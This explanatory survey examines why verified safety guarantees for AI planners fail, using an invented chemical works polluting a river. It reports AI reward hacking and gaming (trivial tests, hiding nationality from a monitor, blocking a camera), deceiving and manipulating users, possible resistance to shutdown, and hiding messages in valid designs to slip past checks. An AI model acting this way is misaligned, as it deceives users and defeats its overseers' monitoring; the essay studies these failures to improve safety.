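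The planner can choose a plan that leads to a leak without aiming for one or even representing one. Neither the specification nor the task objective counts anything after day 30, so the planner will choose a plan that raises output by moving harm from day 20 to day 40. Its plans therefore end up at the time limit as well as the concentration limit. Extending the horizon to 60 days would rule out these drums, but not a drum that lasts 65 days.

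Hydroelectric planners face a milder version of this effect. A schedule that maximizes one month's electricity will run the reservoir down by the last day, because leftover water has no value in the calculation. Planners therefore set a minimum final level or assign a value to the remaining water.

A planner that maximized output over ten years might choose the thick drums even without a rule requiring them, if a leak would shut down the works. But that incentive only protects things that later production depends on.

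### Why true certificates don't add up to a safe future

A certificate guarantees that the plan will keep the river within the limit for 30 days if the river starts in a certain condition. It supports the next certificate only if the plan also leaves the river in a condition from which another safe plan is possible, but the 30-day limit on the water does not require this.

If the world model leaves out the mud, the 51st certificate will simply be false. Engineers can prevent this by adding a running total to the model. Let s be the percentage of the mud's capacity in use, and suppose the 2% is a net figure: the works adds 2.5% per period and bacteria break down 0.5%. At an output of x tonnes a day, the total at the end of a period is

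s + 0.025x − 0.5.

With this equation the model is correct about period 51, but the correction comes too late. The river will now exceed its limit whatever the works does, so the verifier rejects every plan. Rejecting plans is usually the safe way for a verifier to fail, but it offers no protection when doing nothing also breaks the rule.

The running total therefore needs a limit of its own, such as s ≤ 98. To set one, somebody must know that the mud stores A, measure its capacity, and find out how full it was when the works opened. The total must also include everyone who uses the river. If ten works each kept a separate count, they would fill the mud within five periods while each one's total was still 10% or less.

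A regulator who didn't want to keep a running total could instead cap every plan at 20 tonnes a day, the output at which the bacteria keep up. But the works would then give up 80 tonnes of output a day from the start, when the mud is still empty.

### Invariants

An invariant is a condition that holds at the start and that every permitted step preserves. It turns a proof about one period into a proof about all of them. For the works, the condition is s ≤ 98, and the verifier must prove two things about each plan that starts with s ≤ 98:

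- the water stays at or below 10 mg/l throughout the 30 days;
- s is still at most 98 at the end.

If the mud starts empty, the condition holds before the first plan. Each plan leaves it true for the next, so by induction the river never exceeds its limit. The works also always has a permitted plan, since producing 20 tonnes a day leaves s unchanged.

Programmers use the same method for loops. They write a condition on an `invariant` line, and a verifier such as Dafny proves that the condition holds when the loop begins and that each pass preserves it. The verifier can't check the loop by running it, because the loop may repeat any number of times.

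The planner still uses its full allowance. It makes 100 tonnes a day for 49 periods, until s reaches 98, and then drops to 20 tonnes a day for good. From then on the river has almost no spare capacity. If engineers had overestimated the mud's capacity by a little over 2%, the mud would already be full at a reading of 98%.

An invariant also depends far more on the world model than a 30-day certificate does. The equation for the mud must be right for every state that the invariant allows, and it must stay right indefinitely. A warm decade that killed the bacteria would make the proof worthless. If the model has some fixed chance of being wrong in each period, the chance that the guarantee still holds falls towards zero over time. If the errors are normally distributed, like those in the previous section, no guarantee can be certain, because there is always some chance of an error large enough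 to break any limit.

### Planning ahead with a safe place to stop

Many industrial controllers use model predictive control. At every step, the controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first of them, measures the result and plans again. Replanning corrects small errors, but the controller can still reach a state where no available action keeps the system within its limits.

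Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second and needs 90 metres to stop, because its brakes can slow it by only 5 metres per second every second. A controller that plans two seconds ahead covers only the next 60 metres of road. If a wall is 70 metres away, continuing at full speed is a valid plan because the car won't reach the wall within two seconds, but no later plan can prevent the crash.

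Control engineers want recursive feasibility: if the controller has a valid plan now, it will have one at every later step. They usually get it by requiring each plan to end in a terminal set, a set of states in which a simple backup rule can keep the system within its limits forever. The proof is short. Suppose the current plan consists of the actions

u₀, u₁, …, u_{N−1}

and ends in the terminal set. After carrying out u₀, the controller can always use

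u₁, …, u_{N−1}, followed by one action of the backup rule.

The last action keeps the system inside the terminal set, so this is again a valid plan. The controller may look for a better plan, but it can fall back on this one.

For the car, the terminal set could be "stationary and clear of the wall". A controller that plans two seconds ahead could then never exceed 10 metres per second, because it must be able to stop within those two seconds. To drive at 30 metres per second, it would have to plan six seconds ahead. If the horizon is too short, the terminal set forces the car to drive more slowly, whereas without a terminal set the car would crash.

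This method requires less of the world model than an invariant covering all of the system's behaviour. The model has to be accurate over the length of the plan, but beyond that only for the backup rule. Long-run accuracy is easy to achieve for a parked car. Shutting down, the obvious backup for the works, is safe only while there is still room for the mud, so the model has to include the mud here too.

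The short proof also assumes that u₀ leads exactly where the model predicted. If it doesn't, the rest of the old plan may no longer fit within the limits. Robust versions of the method tighten the limits along the plan and use a terminal set that can withstand every disturbance in an assumed range. They fail if a disturbance falls outside that range.

### Agents whose separate actions all look safe

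Software agents built on language models have the same problem with memory. *SafetyDrift* (2026) defines safety drift as a sequence in which every action counts as safe in its immediate context but the sequence as a whole violates a safety property. For example, reading an internal document and sending an email can each count as safe, but an agent that reads a document containing credentials and then sends an email may have leaked them.

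*SafetyDrift* argues that a monitor that judges each step independently can't, even in principle, detect this. That is true if the monitor has no memory, but one that records a single fact, whether the agent has read any credentials, can still work step by step and stop the email. This record serves the same purpose as the running total for the mud. It is difficult to know in advance which facts to record, because there are many more ways to combine harmless actions in an office than to fill up a riverbed.

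Several recent systems try to learn what to remember. *DreamGuard* (2026) compresses the agent's history and proposed action into an internal state, estimates immediate and accumulated risk, and then allows, holds or blocks the action. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) intervenes earlier, giving the model evidence from the whole history before it generates its next action. Both rely on learned estimates, so neither gives the kind of guarantee an invariant does.

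The timing of a warning matters as much as memory. *PASTABench* (2026), a benchmark for such warnings, marks the turn in each sequence when the first sign of risk appears and the turn when continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A verdict on the complete sequence comes after both. For the works, the first sign appears in period 1 and the last chance to act is in period 50, which leaves about four years, while an agent on a computer may have a few turns.

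*AURA-Eval* (2026) tests whether agents act safely, including when they have no safe way to complete a task. It cuts off records of agents' work at a safety-critical decision and asks a model for the next action. Some of its 1,249 test items come in pairs that share a goal, but only one item in each pair offers a safe way to do what the user asked. Frontier models acted unsafely in 5–7% of cases when a safe way existed and in 27–40% when none did. These rates don't measure how often a step-by-step check lets a harmful sequence through, but they suggest that a check should keep agents out of situations where only refusal is safe, rather than rely on them to refuse.

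### Utility functions with an end date

Some proposals deliberately shorten the horizon. For example, Dalrymple's fail-safe against lock-in is a time-bounded utility function, which adds up the value of outcomes until a date T and ignores everything afterwards. A system that maximizes it gains nothing by controlling what happens after T, so it has less reason to seize lasting power.

Dalrymple's critic in the 2024 online discussion asked whether this also removes any guarantee that outcomes after T will be acceptable. It does if the specification ends on the same date as the utility function. This is the case for the planner with the thin drums, so neither its utility function nor its specification covers day 40.

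But the two dates don't have to match. The planner's score could count tonnes for only 30 days, while the verifier requires every plan to end with s ≤ 98 and no waste in drums that will rust. Nothing after day 30 would then affect the planner's score, but its plans would still have to leave the river in good condition. This keeps most of what Dalrymple wanted from the time limit. It doesn't make the specification any easier to write, since somebody still has to define good condition.

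Defenders of short horizons also argue that people alive at time T care about what happens afterward. If the objective is a world that those people want, a system judged only on results up to T will still avoid leaving them a disaster due a year later. This works only if the objective reflects what people would want if they were informed. Somebody who looks at the river on day 30 sees clean water and intact drums, and may approve of the result without knowing that the drums will leak later.

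A related idea is a shutdown timer, which changes the reward on a set date so that the system then scores only by being off. But the system might resist attempts to switch it off early, and it might try to keep influence beyond the date to make sure that it really had shut down.

### Shortening the horizon in training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested a short horizon in the training of AI agents. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, so an agent can learn to set something up in one step and profit in a later one. MONA trains each action only on its immediate reward plus an approval score:

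maximize r(immediate) + r(approval).

The approval score is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what the action leads to. The agent can therefore learn long-term plans, but only those whose steps look sensible to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, using the same rewards for both.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned reward for correct tests, but nobody checked whether they covered the problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that poor code could pass. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

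In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the decision step responded to the difference. The MONA model performed about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions barely changed when the researchers swapped the nationality label.

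The third was a small grid on which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode once it detected a block going in. With a long optimization horizon, the agent blocked the camera with one of the blocks to collect the reward twice. With a horizon of one step, it did the task as intended. When the researchers added noise to the approval score, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with heavy noise, there was a horizon length at which it did the task without cheating.

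The result depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval score. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with each summary. The model soon learned to pass nationality to the frozen copy, even though it was still trained only on immediate reward.

Both language-model environments have only two steps, so the evidence about longer sequences comes entirely from the grid. In the programming task, the researchers also had to tell the model that it was a bad programmer, because otherwise training had little to improve. MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and prints the expected answers. It also gives up good strategies that no overseer would understand in advance, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems.

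MONA shortens the horizon over which training rewards an agent but does not change the verified horizon. It would help against a planner that spent one month getting a water sensor moved so that it could produce more the next, because the later gain would no longer count in favour of moving the sensor. MONA alone would do nothing about the mud, because the works earns its full reward for each month's output in that month. This falls outside Farquhar and colleagues' definition of a multi-step reward hack, which requires at least two steps that are jointly necessary for the payoff.

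Their advice on step size doesn't help here either. They recommend steps too small for any one of them to have an unacceptable effect, which makes cheating within a step easier to spot. But when harm builds up across steps, smaller steps make each contribution harder to notice. A daily plan would fill less than 0.07% of the mud, so an overseer who judged it without a running total would have every reason to approve it.

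## How does optimization exploit errors in the world model?

An optimizer exploits an error in the world model when it chooses a plan because the model overestimates how good the result will be. Its actions can also make an assumption behind the proof false, after which the proof no longer limits what the optimizer does.

### Winning by breaking an assumption

In reactive synthesis, a program builds a controller automatically from a logical specification. An engineer writes down what the environment will do and what the controller must achieve. The program then looks for a controller that makes the following statement true however the environment behaves:

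assumptions → guarantees

A specification of the form "if the assumptions hold, then the guarantees hold" is logically true whenever an assumption is false, so a controller can meet it by making an assumption false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if all the players stay fit, then injures one of them.

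In their worked example, a controller must answer every request with a grant in the next step. The specification assumes that requests keep coming indefinitely and that nobody repeats a request before receiving a grant. Suppose the controller never grants anything. After the first request, the environment can only repeat it or stay silent forever, and either breaks an assumption. An assumption also fails if no request ever arrives. A controller that does nothing therefore meets the specification.

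The chemical works could do the same. Suppose its specification limits substance A to 10 mg/l only when the river's flow is at least 50 cubic metres per second, and the works draws its cooling water from the river. If it pumps out enough water to reduce the flow to 49, the limit no longer applies, so a planner that maximizes tonnage has a reason to do this.

Bloem and colleagues attribute the problem to how standard synthesis ranks possible outcomes. The table compares that ranking with two alternatives. Higher numbers are better, and only the order within each column matters.

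| Assumptions | Guarantees | Standard | Error-resilient | Cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Met | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Broken | Met | 1 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Hold | Not met | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Broken | Not met | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Under the standard ranking, a flight control system designed for fewer than 100 simultaneous arrivals may stop serving planes altogether when 100 or more arrive at once. The error-resilient ranking ranks the system higher if it keeps serving them. The cooperative ranking also ranks a system that breaks the assumptions and fails below one that fails without breaking them.

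The paper offers no complete repair and concludes that each method it surveys falls short in at least one respect. One widely used method requires a controller to keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions. This rules out the controller that never grants anything. But if the specification requires only an eventual grant, the controller can use the same trick, because it never fails at any particular moment. The method wouldn't protect the river either, since the works could lower the flow first and raise its output afterwards.

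A stricter check is whether the environment can satisfy the assumptions made about it whatever the controller does. The river would fail this check, so the engineers would know to make the flow a guarantee that the works has to meet. Bloem and colleagues consider the condition rather strong, because many useful controllers affect the parts of the environment that the assumptions cover.

In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) put a weaker condition into the synthesis algorithm itself, requiring that the environment always still have some way to fulfil its assumptions. Their example is a six-cell maze in which a robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners. The specification assumes that a moving obstacle keeps visiting the other two. A standard synthesis tool produced a robot that moves into one of the obstacle's corners and stays there forever.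 The obstacle can then never reach that corner, so the assumption fails and the robot meets its specification without continuing to visit its own corners.

The standard algorithm blocked the obstacle in all five test mazes where this was possible. The new algorithm is designed so that it never blocks the obstacle, but it is slower. In a maze with 20 goals for each side, it took 201 seconds instead of 21, and its strategy had 5,799 states instead of 64. Much of the size difference is due to blocking being a simple strategy. When the researchers changed the rules so that the robot could no longer block the obstacle, the standard algorithm's strategy had 3,926 states and the new one's had 6,000.

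This repair still depends on an accurate model of the environment. Majumdar and colleagues point out that the obstacle might have to return to its starting corner to recharge a battery. If the model leaves that out, the robot may keep open a route that the obstacle can't use. The method also protects only assumptions that something will keep happening, such as repeated visits to a corner, so by itself it would not stop the works from draining the river.

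### Plans that succeed only in the model

In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of how its environment responds to actions, then plans or trains inside that model. Model exploitation happens when the agent finds behaviour that scores well only because the model is wrong. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) gives the example of an agent that passes through the walls of a simulated maze because its learned model allows it. Such errors are most likely where the model had little training data. The agent doesn't need to know that the model is wrong, because the shortcut gets the highest predicted score.

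*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper shows mathematically that when an agent can freely adjust its action probabilities, every imperfect model is exploitable unless its errors leave the whole ranking intact or make all policies look equally good. This holds even if the agent considers only policies that are close to the best. Limiting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't guarantee that exploitation can be avoided, although it does guarantee this for reward hacking.

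The paper also gives a limit on how much the model and reality can disagree about which of two policies is better. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1 point, and the model assigns at most 0.1% of the probability to the wrong next outcomes. If the agent effectively plans 10 steps ahead, one policy can't beat another by more than about 0.09 points in the model and also lose to it by more than that in reality, out of a possible 10 points. If the agent plans ten times as far ahead, the limit is about a hundred times as large, or about 9 points out of a possible 100.

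Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, measured how often plans that were safe in a learned model failed outside it. A simulated robot had to reach a series of goals without entering any of eight hazards, and an episode ended at the first violation. The model had learned from about 880,000 recorded steps. At every step, the planner looked ten steps ahead and tried to keep the predicted distance from the hazards above a set margin. Younger calls a plan certified if it satisfies this constraint in the model and no small change would improve it, which is a numerical check and not a formal proof.

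With no margin, the planner certified 97% of its steps, but 57% of episodes ended in a violation. A margin of 0.5 metres reduced violations to 7% of episodes, but the average reward fell to about a third of its best value. On a harder task with more obstacles, violations fell from 37% to 13% with a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres, then rose to 43% at 0.5 metres, where the planner often found no plan that satisfied the constraint. Each percentage comes from only 30 episodes.

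These results show that a plan can be safe in a model and unsafe in reality, but they don't show that better optimization made the problem worse. Younger compared the planner with methods that sample many plans and keep the best. The model overestimated the reward for all of them, and no more for the main planner than for the others.

*Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) tests the effect of optimization more directly by making the same kind of planner search harder. When the planner used a score learned from preferences, harder search lowered the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect score, harder search maintained or improved the return on every task but one. The errors here were in the learned score, not in the model of how the robot moves, but a planner can exploit both in the same way.

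The planner in *Dream-MPC* (2026) seems not to have exploited its model. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on a task in which an agent swings up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests this is because the planner looked only a short way ahead and because replanning at every step corrected some of the model's errors. This fits the theory about horizons, but it covers only one task, and an accurate prediction of total reward doesn't rule out a rare accident.

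### Rounding errors and unverified code

A proof can also fail because of an assumption about the computer. Many programs that verify neural networks treat the network's calculations as if they used exact real numbers. Computers actually use floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so they round the result of every operation.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned this difference into an attack on image classifiers. The verifier was supposed to prove that no small change to the pixels of a given image would alter the classifier's answer. The attack had three steps:

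1. Dim a natural image until the verifier only just certifies it.
2. Within the permitted changes, find the version of the image that brings the classifier closest to a different answer.
3. Make tiny random changes to that version, of about two ten-millionths of the brightness range, until rounding errors tip the classifier over.

The attack found images that changed the classifier's answer, although the verifier had ruled out any such images. Different implementations of the same network round numbers differently, so each needed its own attack. The attack searched for images close enough to the boundary for these tiny rounding errors to matter, which a random photograph would rarely be.

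The failed assumption was mainly in the model of the network's arithmetic, although the verifier also used floating-point numbers and could make its own errors. Jia and Rinard argue that tuning the verifier's settings can't solve the problem. The verifier has to account for rounding, or the network has to use restricted arithmetic that avoids it.

In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found similar gaps in distributed systems, in which several computers work together over a network. They examined three systems with formally verified components and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were where verified code met unverified code, such as the parts that handle files and network messages. The proofs had made false assumptions about how those parts behaved. Other bugs were in the specifications and the verification tools. The researchers found none in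 the distributed protocols that the proofs covered, so the proofs had worked where their assumptions held. Ordinary testing and reading the code were enough to find the bugs, without any optimization against the systems.

### How much does a small error rate guarantee?

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' rule, a guarantee over n steps holds with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error rate ε of one in a thousand per step and 1,000 steps, this is

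0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 37%.

To guarantee a 99% probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps, the error rate would have to be about one in 100,000 per step. The rule gives a minimum, and the real probability may be much higher, since many errors in a model do no harm.

The rule works if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, given that the model has been right so far. An average error rate of at most ε isn't enough. Suppose the model makes exactly one error in every 1,000 steps, at a random step. The chance of an error at any particular step is 0.1%, but the chance of getting through all 1,000 steps without one is zero.

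More seriously, the error rate depends on the policy. Suppose the works can run its equipment in 1,000 ways, and the model wrongly predicts low emissions for just one of them. Operators who choose at random would use that method on one day in a thousand, so ε is 0.001. But if the wrong prediction makes the method look clean enough to allow more output, the planner will choose it every day, so its ε is 1 and the rule guarantees nothing.

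*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) describes the same problem in a warehouse. A delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor finds a shortcut with a high predicted reward. Its model predicts the shortcut is safe, but has no data on the forklifts that drive there. Current estimates of a model's error often assume the agent will keep visiting the same places, which stops being true when its policy changes.

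One solution is to use an ε that holds for every situation and every action, as the theorem about planning horizons does. No policy can then raise the error rate above ε. But nobody can establish such a bound just by sampling ordinary operation, because a single untested combination of situation and action may exceed it. The alternative is to test the model on plans the optimizer picks, as Thind and colleagues did with their chemical plants. That is safe in a simulator, but at a real river the test itself could cause harm.

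Dalrymple and colleagues respond to doubts about world models by arguing that if an AI system could reliably carry out complicated dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is weaker than it looks, because carrying out a dangerous plan requires accurate predictions only along that plan's path, whereas verification requires them for every plan the optimizer might propose.

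### Which remedies help?

A verifier can check a plan against a set of models instead of one, which has the same effect as a sound overapproximation. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for modelling people, whose behaviour is too complex to predict exactly. As long as the set contains the true model, the guarantee holds however hard the optimizer searches.

The set of models may still not include an accurate one. If engineers train ten models of the river on records from wet years, all ten may underestimate the concentration in a dry summer, so their agreement would not be evidence that they are right. Delgrange discusses a method that accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under every model consistent with the data. The method works in small settings, but it needs a lot of data and doesn't scale to general settings.

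Many learning methods instead penalize an agent for entering situations where the model is uncertain. Bhamidipaty and colleagues object that this also keeps the agent from useful behaviour it hasn't tried, and propose repairing the model. Their method collects judgments about which of two imagined sequences looks more physically realistic, and concentrates these comparisons where the model is most uncertain. In mazes of ten by ten cells, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the comparisons were spread evenly. The experiment measured the model's accuracy, not whether an agent stopped exploiting it, and an optimizer could still exploit the remaining errors.

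A runtime monitor compares what happens during operation with what the model allows, and switches to a safe fallback when the two disagree. ModelPlex, a method developed by Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer, derives such a monitor from a verified model. At the works, the monitor could compare each day's measurements with the predicted range and cut output to 20 tonnes a day if they fell outside it. It could also check the model's assumptions. If pumping reduced the flow below 50 cubic metres per second, the fallback would cut output, so the planner would gain nothing by draining the river.

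The fallback has to work from wherever the system is when the alarm sounds. If the concentration can rise by 0.5 mg/l between measurements, the works must act at 9.5 mg/l, or even earlier if the river responds slowly. Proving that the fallback is safe also requires a model, and because the alarm has just shown that the main model is wrong, the fallback should rely on as little of it as possible. A monitor can't help if the first sign of an error is irreversible harm.

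In Younger's experiments with margins of at least 0.1 metres, 93–98% of each planner's violations came after the model had flagged the plan as unsafe. The robot carried on because it had no fallback. Stopping might have prevented some of these violations, but Younger leaves that for future work.

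## How can a verified output do harm through variables the model omits?

Substance B, the pollutant missing from the planner's world model, is an invented example. In real systems, the omitted variable may be a radio signal, the time a program takes to answer, or a person's state of mind.

### Which omissions are harmless?

The effects of an output can reach the things people value by three routes:

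- output → modelled variables → things people value
- output → omitted variables → modelled variables → things people value
- output → omitted variables → things people value

A sound overapproximation, which overstates the range of what could happen, can allow for an omitted variable that affects the modelled ones. Suppose production warms the river, and warm water breaks down less of substance A. The engineers don't have to model the temperature if they know the warming can raise the concentration by at most 20%. They can plan for 0.12x mg/l instead of 0.1x, and the limit will hold at any output up to about 83 tonnes a day.

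Dalrymple and colleagues formalize this idea as a sound abstraction. Roughly, each state of the real system must correspond to one or more states of the model, and whenever the real system can change state, the model must allow a matching change. If a proof shows that the model never breaks a requirement, the real system never breaks it either. But this works only for requirements that engineers can state in the model's variables. A model that tracks only A can be a sound abstraction of a river full of B, and no margin on A will protect people from B.

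Omitting a variable is also harmless if it affects nothing that people value. If nobody can hear the hum of the pumps at the works, the engineers can leave it out of the model. But they have to make that judgement before they build the model, usually with ordinary outputs in mind. If the planner then chooses much faster pumps, the hum may keep the neighbours awake.

Modelling the physics in more detail doesn't necessarily help. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that even a perfect model of physical dynamics isn't enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic to humans, because that also depends on facts about human cells.

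### Circuits that used more than their wiring

A planner that searches only inside its world model can't aim for an effect that the model omits. The planner at the works switched off the filters to save electricity, and the pollution was a by-product. A search that tests its candidates in the real world can also find effects that the model omits and that raise the score, as two experiments in electronics show.

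Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a reconfigurable chip that could distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The algorithm favoured the best-scoring chip settings, combined and mutated them, and tested every new version on the chip itself. The score depended on the difference between the circuit's average output voltages for the two tones. The circuit had 100 logic cells but no clock or outside components, although each cell reacted about 100,000 times faster than the tones changed.

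After about 4,100 generations, the best circuit seemed to do this perfectly. To find out which cells it needed, Thompson used a program that fixed the output of one random cell at a time and left it fixed if performance didn't drop. Only 32 cells mattered. Some of them had no wired path to the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case severely. Thompson suspected that they affected their neighbours through the power supply or by electromagnetic coupling. Using a model that contained only the wiring, an engineer could have correctly proved that these cells were irrelevant.

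*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a similar search that Layzell had run with ten transistors. The goal was a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that generates its own regular signal. The score rewarded a strong output and a steady frequency close to the target. Half of the 20 runs produced working oscillators.

Some other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and their frequency kept jumping. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, using tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The radio signals were steady enough during each two-millisecond test to earn a good score. Layzell had rewarded strong signals even if they were only noise, because otherwise the search never got started.

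The circuits also used other equipment in the laboratory. In earlier experiments, some circuits worked only while plugged into the oscilloscope that measured them. Some of the new oscillators stopped when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

Neither experiment involved a proof, and the circuits did no harm. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because experimenters simulate only the influences they think are relevant. Searching inside a model therefore keeps an optimizer from finding channels its designers don't know about, but only until the optimizer learns from real-world results.

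The researchers exposed several of these dependencies by changing something that should have made no difference, such as an unconnected cell or a soldering iron. Engineers can test a verified system the same way, but they can only change things they think of. Thompson also proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures, so that a circuit couldn't succeed by relying on the quirks of one chip.

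### Correct programs that leak secrets

Software can do similar harm through side channels, which reveal information through physical effects of a computation, such as how long it takes, rather than through its result. Suppose an AI system has to write the fastest program that provably accepts one eight-letter password and rejects everything else. A program that compares all eight letters before answering and one that stops at the first wrong letter both meet this specification, but the second is faster, so the system chooses it. An attacker who times the answers can then work out the password one letter at a time, in at most 208 guesses instead of about 209 billion.

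Proofs of correctness usually cover the values a program computes, but not its running time or two effects of modern hardware, speculative execution and memory disturbance. In speculative execution, a processor predicts which instructions it will need and runs them early. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, but traces remain in its fast memory, and another program may be able to recover secrets from them. In memory disturbance, a program that accesses one row of memory cells very often can flip bits in neighbouring rows, although the proof assumes that memory changes only when a program writes to it.

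Verification can still help a lot against attackers. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for a programme at the British government research agency ARIA, Ammann reports that verified components such as the seL4 kernel held up under sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The programme hopes to later verify code against models of the hardware, which would close the channels those models include.

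The plan also calls for runtime monitors, but these can reveal an omitted variable only if it affects something they measure. At the works, a monitor that measured only A would not detect B.

### Systems that change their users

A recommendation system scored on how well it predicts users' clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its users more predictable. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied when a learning system starts to use the second method. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if it exists but doesn't affect what the system learns, for example because training considers only immediate results. They found that a small change to the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

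In one of their tests, a game, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. Cooperating therefore represents any action that changes the environment now for a later benefit, such as shaping users' tastes. The researchers trained agents only on the current round's reward, so the agents should have learned to defect, and under a simple algorithm they did.

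Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth. Many populations then learned to cooperate, although each agent still learned from immediate reward alone. Agents that happened to cooperate did better over several rounds, so the selection step copied them. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, failed the test in three of five runs even without such selection. Selection could also undermine MONA, which trains each action on its immediate reward plus an overseer's approval. If developers choose among the trained models by their long-run results, they may bring the longer horizon back.

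The researchers also built a toy news site. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw visited more often. With population-based training, the recommender's predictions improved faster, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster and further. Typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. At equal accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than the others when accuracy was above 60%, but less when it was lower. Krueger and colleagues had designed the site so that both interests and the mix of users could change, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase that change.

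They tried to remove the incentive by rotating the agents through several copies of the environment, so that an agent that invested in one copy left the benefit to the next agent. This is similar to Thompson's plan to test circuits on several chips. The rotation reduced cooperation to nearly normal levels in most versions of the game, but it did not work well on the news site.

*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) describes the same loop on real platforms, where recommendations change what users do and the systems then train on that behaviour, so small initial differences grow.

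Language models that learn from users' ratings have a similar incentive. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, to get positive feedback from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. When a booking tool failed, the model told users it had booked their tickets, or tried to talk them out of the trip by mentioning the weather at their destination. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the drawbacks.

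In the therapy conversations, Williams and colleagues tested what happens when only 2% of users reward the model for encouraging harmful habits. The model learned to recognize these users from signs that they were gullible or depended on the chatbot, and behaved appropriately with everyone else. Adding safety examples to the training data hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, but it improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out problematic conversations with another language model worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. All the users were simulated, and the researchers concede that the feedback in the smoking example was unrealistic.

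*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites a study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered users towards harmful financial and emotional decisions without being told which tactics to use. Because the researchers supplied the objectives, the study is evidence of what chatbots can do, but not of what objectives ordinary training would give them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that current training on human feedback may reward manipulation, but there is little evidence on how much more manipulative AI systems will become. One study it cites suggests that models become about 1.8 percentage points more persuasive with each tenfold increase in training compute.

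### Messages hidden in valid designs

An AI system could also influence people through details that no specification mentions. In the 2024 online discussion of the framework, Dalrymple acknowledged that a malicious system might hide harmful messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design and then prove that the design meets its specification. Suppose a bridge has 1,000 bolts, each of which can point either way without affecting the bridge's strength. Their directions could encode 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, and every arrangement would still have a valid proof.

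Dalrymple expected the right kind of training to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. The training objective would come from generative flow networks, which learn to produce each output with a probability proportional to its score instead of always producing the best one. Dalrymple thought this would penalize a system for making needlessly complicated designs and for strongly favouring some designs over others that are equally complex. If the training worked perfectly, the bolts would point in random directions.

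The critic in the discussion replied that a system can also manipulate people by leaving information out. A design report that omits a known weakness is shorter than one that mentions it, so a penalty on complexity would not discourage the omission. The critic also expected such penalties to remove some helpful outputs, and said the approach only shows that no problems have been found so far, which is not a guarantee. The critic granted that manipulating people indirectly without adding much complexity is probably very hard, but thought highly capable systems could do many very hard things.

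Williams and colleagues' results support the critic's point about omission. Their small model learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions, and checking that every statement was true would not have caught this.

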